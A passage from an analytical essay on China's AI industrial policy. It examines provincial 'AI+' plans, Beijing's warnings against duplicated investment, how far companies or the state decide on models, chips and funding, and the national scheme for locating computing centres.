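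Provinces that ignored the 2017 Plan have been quicker to respond to "AI+". Inner Mongolia, one of the seven without an AI plan in 2023, issued an "AI+" plan in 2026. In May, the industrial city of Baotou in Inner Mongolia followed with *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026), which cites both the State Council's document and Inner Mongolia's as its basis. The directive had passed down two levels of government, though by then ChatGPT and DeepSeek had also made AI attractive to mayors across China.

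### Warnings against following the crowd

In July 2025, less than three months after he urged the Politburo to promote AI, Xi complained that new local projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). His complaint had some basis, since Guizhou, Shandong, Anhui, Tianjin and Sichuan had all promised more computing capacity in early 2024, as *China Electronics News* reported at the time.

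At a briefing on "AI+" on 29 August 2025, NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to avoid a "follow-the-crowd" approach, according to Fortune. The NDRC also promised trials of consumer subsidies for AI products and vouchers to help companies pay for computing power, as Nurmamat reports in *China doubles down on AI*. A year later the agency warned local governments against rushing blindly into robotics, but again announced new support for the industry, according to MLex's *China cautions local governments against indiscriminate robotics investment* (2026).

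Provincial leaders could reasonably find Xi's messages confusing. In March 2026 he urged Jiangsu to take the lead in technology-driven growth, and its officials responded with plans for AI infrastructure, according to The Standard's *China's Jiangsu touts AI industrial push as Xi urges province to lead*. If every province thinks it is among those that should lead, they will all respond to his warning with the same plans they make when he encourages them.

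### What the new provincial plans contain

All 31 provinces have published five-year outlines for 2026 to 2030. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in them, or about 45 per province.

| Commitment in the five-year outline | Provinces, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Develop high-quality datasets | 27 |
| Strengthen or optimise computing infrastructure | 23 |
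| Make further arrangements for the six "AI+" fields | 18 |
| Develop models and algorithms | 17 |
| Support general-purpose large models | 9 |

The overlap in datasets may be harmless. Fujian plans maritime data, while Ningxia wants data on its wine industry and texts in Chinese and Arabic, and neither province's data would make the other's redundant. General-purpose models are harder to justify as a local speciality, because one good model can serve the whole country. Nine provinces are backing the development of general-purpose models, though MIIT's manufacturing plan calls for only a handful of them.

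Provinces have specialised to some extent. Anhui, which has a strong car industry, plans a model for smart electric vehicles. Zhejiang is concentrating on AI computers, phones and wearable devices, while Guangdong wants AI in every industry, according to China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026*. The same survey finds the big provinces converging on robotics and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. Provinces can overlap in narrower fields too. People's Daily presents AI tourism as a way to use Henan's cultural riches, but Jiangsu also has a three-year, 20-task plan for it, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Rolls Out AI + Cultural Tourism Action Plan* (2026).

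Some officials are still setting targets above the national ones. Under its "AI+" plan, Chongqing wants smart terminals and agents to pass 80% penetration by 2027, ten points above the State Council's figure. But *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets the city's 2030 target at 90%, the same as the national one.

### Has Beijing stopped any projects?

Beijing's repeated warnings may suggest that local governments are ignoring them. The NDRC still needed to warn about robotics 13 months after Xi's question in July 2025, and 23 provinces still plan to strengthen or optimise computing infrastructure, one of the three areas he named.

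That inference is weaker than it looks, because People's Daily gives no comparable count from before Xi spoke. The number could have fallen from 31 or risen from 15. Officials may also have shelved some projects in response, and shelved projects rarely make the news. The robotics warning concerned a newer craze, so it doesn't show that the earlier warning about AI had failed.

Beijing may also want some duplication. At the August 2025 briefing the NDRC said it hoped to nurture more "dark horses", probably with DeepSeek in mind. Officials can't know which city will produce the next one, so ten cities trying may be better than one, even if nine waste their money. On this view, competition is part of the policy, and the warnings are meant to limit the waste.

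Evidence of central control would include a case where the NDRC refused to approve a computing centre, merged two provincial robotics programmes, or cancelled an AI park against a governor's wishes. The published accounts of its warnings in August 2025 and August 2026 include no such case and don't identify any province that had gone too far. The agency may have blocked projects privately, since neither it nor a disappointed governor would have much reason to publicise a refusal. The October 2026 opinions include penalties for blind investment, but these are too recent for the lack of a publicised AI case to mean much.

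## Which decisions do companies make, and which does Beijing make?

Companies' interests, like those of provinces, can conflict with Beijing's, and who prevails depends on the decision. Companies have largely chosen which AI models to build. Beijing has had more say over who must use AI and which regions should host computing centres. The two sides' interests conflict most over chips.

| Decision | Who decided, in the documented cases |
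|---|---|
| Which model to build | The companies |
| Who pays | Mainly companies at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba; state funds for much else |
| Whether to publish a model's weights (the files needed to run it) | Apparently the companies |
| Who must adopt AI | Beijing, for state-owned companies |
| Which chips to use | Beijing where public money is involved; otherwise largely the companies |
| Where computing centres go | Beijing picks the regions; provinces and companies pick the projects |

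### Three private developers

DeepSeek is the clearest case of private initiative. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023 with the fund's money. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research and experiments. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) says that the success of China's developers seemingly surprised the country's leaders. If so, the leaders probably hadn't planned it.

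Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was also founded in 2023. Alibaba, an early backer, paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of it. In February 2025, two months before the Politburo session, Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. That is more than six times the size of the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund and more than seven times the size of a 51-billion-yuan fund that central state-owned companies backed in October 2025. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, describes the latter fund, which covers AI, quantum technology and other strategic fields.

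Those two funds are only a small part of the state's money. Government guidance funds invest public capital in favoured industries. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan, while DiPippo and colleagues put them at more than 13 trillion, of which the funds had invested only about half. Both totals cover all industries. Local funds must usually invest in their own province or city, so local officials often decide where even public money goes.

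The decision to publish weights also seems to have come from companies. Alibaba and Tencent were developing increasingly sophisticated open-source models by the end of 2024, months before the State Council backed open-source AI in the AI+ Opinions. Singer and Sheehan do not mention any order requiring companies to publish. Officials could probably stop a company from publishing, but that gives them less control than choosing the strategy would.

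Officials took a closer interest in DeepSeek after it succeeded. Authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. Singer and Sheehan read this as a sign of tighter state control, and the handing in of passports does suggest concern about state secrets. But the order to headhunters also serves Zhejiang's interest in keeping its best-known AI engineers from leaving for Beijing or Shenzhen.

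### State-owned companies

The central government owns about 100 large corporate groups, which answer to an agency called SASAC. Their party secretaries also chair their boards, so their leaders can hardly treat "AI+" as optional.

SASAC has published around 100 uses of AI as examples for these companies, in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. The companies have built more than 100 industry-specific models and over 1,000 datasets, and SASAC has guided the state telecom operators to speed up work on AI computing clusters. At the steelmaker Baowu, AI now controls a furnace from mixing the ingredients to removing the slag, and brings in tens of millions of yuan a year. That is a modest sum for the world's largest steel producer, and Baowu's managers would presumably have wanted it without any instruction.

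Adoption that makes little commercial sense would be better evidence of direction from Beijing. Singer and Sheehan come closer to providing such evidence when they describe state-owned companies and local governments rushing to deploy DeepSeek's models in early 2025 despite billions of dollars in debt. They attribute the rush partly to political incentives, and note that the same organisations behaved similarly after the 2017 Plan.

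Beijing can therefore get state-owned companies to start AI projects. Whether it can get their employees to use the results is less clear, because SASAC's figures count use cases, datasets and models rather than the workers or production lines using them.

### Steering without orders

DiPippo and colleagues make the fullest case that central direction is growing. They divide industrial policy under Xi into five channels, which contain 18 instruments:

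| Channel | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Fiscal | Subsidies, tax breaks, research support, government procurement, talent programmes |
| Financial | State equity, directed credit, capital markets |
| Real economy | Cheap inputs, industrial parks, trade and foreign-investment rules |
| Relations with companies | Privileges for state-owned companies, party presence and regulation, support for chosen private firms |
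| Overseas | Belt and Road projects, development finance, industrial parks abroad, technical standards |

One of the subtler instruments is the "golden share", a stake of 1 or 2% that a state body buys in a company and that comes with special rights, such as a board seat, a veto or control over content licences. State bodies hold such stakes in Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A veto lets officials block a decision, but it isn't very useful for getting engineers to build a particular model.

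Rules from September 2025 give domestic goods a 20% price advantage in bids for government contracts. In a hypothetical bid, officials would treat a Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan as though it cost 96,000, so it would beat a foreign server priced at 100,000. Suppliers can still sell whatever they like to other buyers.

According to DiPippo and colleagues, Beijing is shifting from spending towards mandates because its budgets are tight. Subsidies reported by listed companies fell from about 240 billion yuan in 2022 to 182 billion in 2025. Beijing has added purchasing requirements and credit guidance, and in January 2026 it issued lists of what guidance funds may and may not invest in. Mandates pass the cost to the companies and banks that must comply, so Beijing can direct more while spending less. Still, the RAND researchers find that coordination is strongest in setting the agenda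 and weaker in carrying it out.

Cheng and Lim, two legal scholars, reach a different emphasis. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, studied corporate charters, procurement contracts and policy documents, with cases including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and iFlytek. They examine the state in three roles:

- As an investor, it usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while founders often run the business.
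- As a regulator, it sets national goals, and local governments then bring companies into line mostly with subsidies, tax breaks and grants.
- As a buyer, it restricts what companies can do with government data, so many firms develop their products with other data.

The finding about local governments matters most here. Nobody has directed a company that turns down a grant or accepts one for work it already planned to do. However, a phone call from a regulator wouldn't appear in charters or contracts, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents don't capture every channel of influence.

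In *Full Stack*, an earlier RAND paper, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe policy tools at every level of AI, from chips to applications. They expect these tools to speed up China's progress, particularly through support for research, talent and computing. The tools could do this even if companies make all the important choices, since cheap computing power helps a company whatever it decides to build.

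### Limits set in advance, praise given afterwards

The best reply to these examples of private initiative is that companies choose only within limits that Beijing sets. In 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, after its founder Jack Ma criticised them. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan for abusing its market position. AI executives in China know this history, and a company that has never received an order may have guessed what the order would be. DiPippo and colleagues add that Beijing intends to leave fast-moving fields such as AI to private firms, in which case DeepSeek's freedom was a result of government policy.

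This argument is persuasive about politics and content, where executives have good reason to be careful, but it explains much less about technology. Beijing's limits ruled out a chatbot that criticises Xi, but they left hundreds of research programmes open, and Liang's team chose one that worked.

Those who stress private initiative can reply that Beijing often endorses success after the fact. DiPippo and colleagues concede that Beijing tends to increase support for sectors that already have momentum. This makes Beijing's record hard to judge. If officials back ten companies that have already succeeded, a later list of state-backed companies will contain ten successes that appear to result from good planning.

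Singer and Sheehan add that the limits themselves move. In their account, Beijing loosens its hold on companies when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong:

| Period | Beijing's approach |
|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | A crackdown on technology companies, with new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Looser rules, after ChatGPT showed that China was behind |
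| From early 2025 | Unsettled: confidence after DeepSeek, but a weak economy |

Companies helped to soften China's AI rules in 2023. That April the internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were less strict. This is good evidence that companies and scholars can influence Beijing's decisions as well as being bound by them. The broader pattern in AI policy has had only two or three turns, so it is a weak basis for prediction, as Singer and Sheehan seem to recognise when they call the latest period a crossroads.

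### Chips

Chips are the hardest test of whether Beijing can direct companies, because the two want different things. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master high-end chips. A company racing to train a model wants the best chips now, and those usually come from the American company Nvidia.

Beijing has spent heavily on the supply side. Its national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 200 billion in a second round in 2019, then launched a third round of 344 billion in 2024. Senior managers allegedly steered billions to favoured firms, according to corruption investigations in 2022.

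Officials have used both discounts and orders to raise demand for Chinese AI chips. DiPippo and colleagues note that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity prices for data centres that use these chips, because they need more energy for the same work. The discount suggests that many companies wouldn't choose the chips otherwise. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had required new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

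Moonshot's behaviour in 2026 suggests how far those orders reach. In July, days after it released its Kimi K3 model, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres, mainly to run models, though it also asked about training clusters (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). Days later Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China with banned Nvidia B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).

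Much of this comes from an American official or anonymous sources, and some details of the accusations could be wrong. But searching abroad was a plausible business decision, because American law didn't then stop cloud companies from renting Chinese customers chips located in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a US agency mapping the practice in August.

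Washington closed much of that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely.

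If the estimate is roughly right, Moonshot had a great deal to lose by following Xi's call for self-reliance, and it didn't do so voluntarily. The American rule may do more to move it onto Chinese chips than Xi's speech did. None of these reports mentions a Chinese penalty for its use of foreign chips. Beijing may well tolerate them at a laboratory whose models it is proud of, while insisting on Chinese chips in buildings it helps to pay for. That would be a sensible compromise, but it would leave Beijing with firm control over public money and much looser control over what private companies rent abroad.

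### Computing centres

The "East-West Compute Transfer" scheme (东数西算) is Beijing's attempt to plan where computing centres go. Since 2022 it has steered them to eight national hubs. Several are in western regions with plentiful wind and solar power, while much of the demand comes from eastern cities. Officials offer companies favourable terms for land and electricity to get them to move.

Inner Mongolia is the scheme's showpiece. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Electricity costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the air is cold enough to cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year, and data reaches Beijing within five milliseconds. Many companies might have gone there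 for these advantages without a national plan, so the scheme's success there is weak evidence that Beijing could send them somewhere they didn't want to go.

China's AI computing capacity reached 1,590 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations per second) at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 2,185 by June 2026. The June figure was up 177% on a year earlier, so capacity almost tripled in roughly the year after Xi asked whether every province should be building computing capacity. He was objecting to duplication, not to total capacity, so growth concentrated in a few hubs would be consistent with what he wanted.

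Evidence of waste is older and less exact. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. "Up to" could cover a wide range, and demand has since risen a lot as more people use AI. The 2026 accounts from Xinhua and Global Times give capacity but not the rate of use, which would be more useful because a province can raise capacity by buying machines whether or not anyone needs them.

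Beijing's main remedy is to pool existing computing power. Xinhua describes a national platform that is gradually connecting the 31 provinces' platforms, with a marketplace of more than 200 suppliers and 10,000 business users. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) reports that officials want computing power to be as easy to use as electricity and expect the work to take decades.

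Pooling computing capacity works much better for some jobs than others. A hospital that wants to run a model for its patients can use spare machines almost anywhere. But training a large model usually requires thousands of similar chips with very fast connections, preferably in one place, so ten half-empty centres in ten provinces, each with different chips, can't replace one good training cluster. If local officials built the wrong kind of centre, a national marketplace can help sell some of its capacity but can't undo their decision.

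In September 2026 the industry ministry said it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the monitoring covers use as well as capacity, Beijing should now be able to tell which centres are idle before it lets their owners build more, which might prevent more unneeded building.
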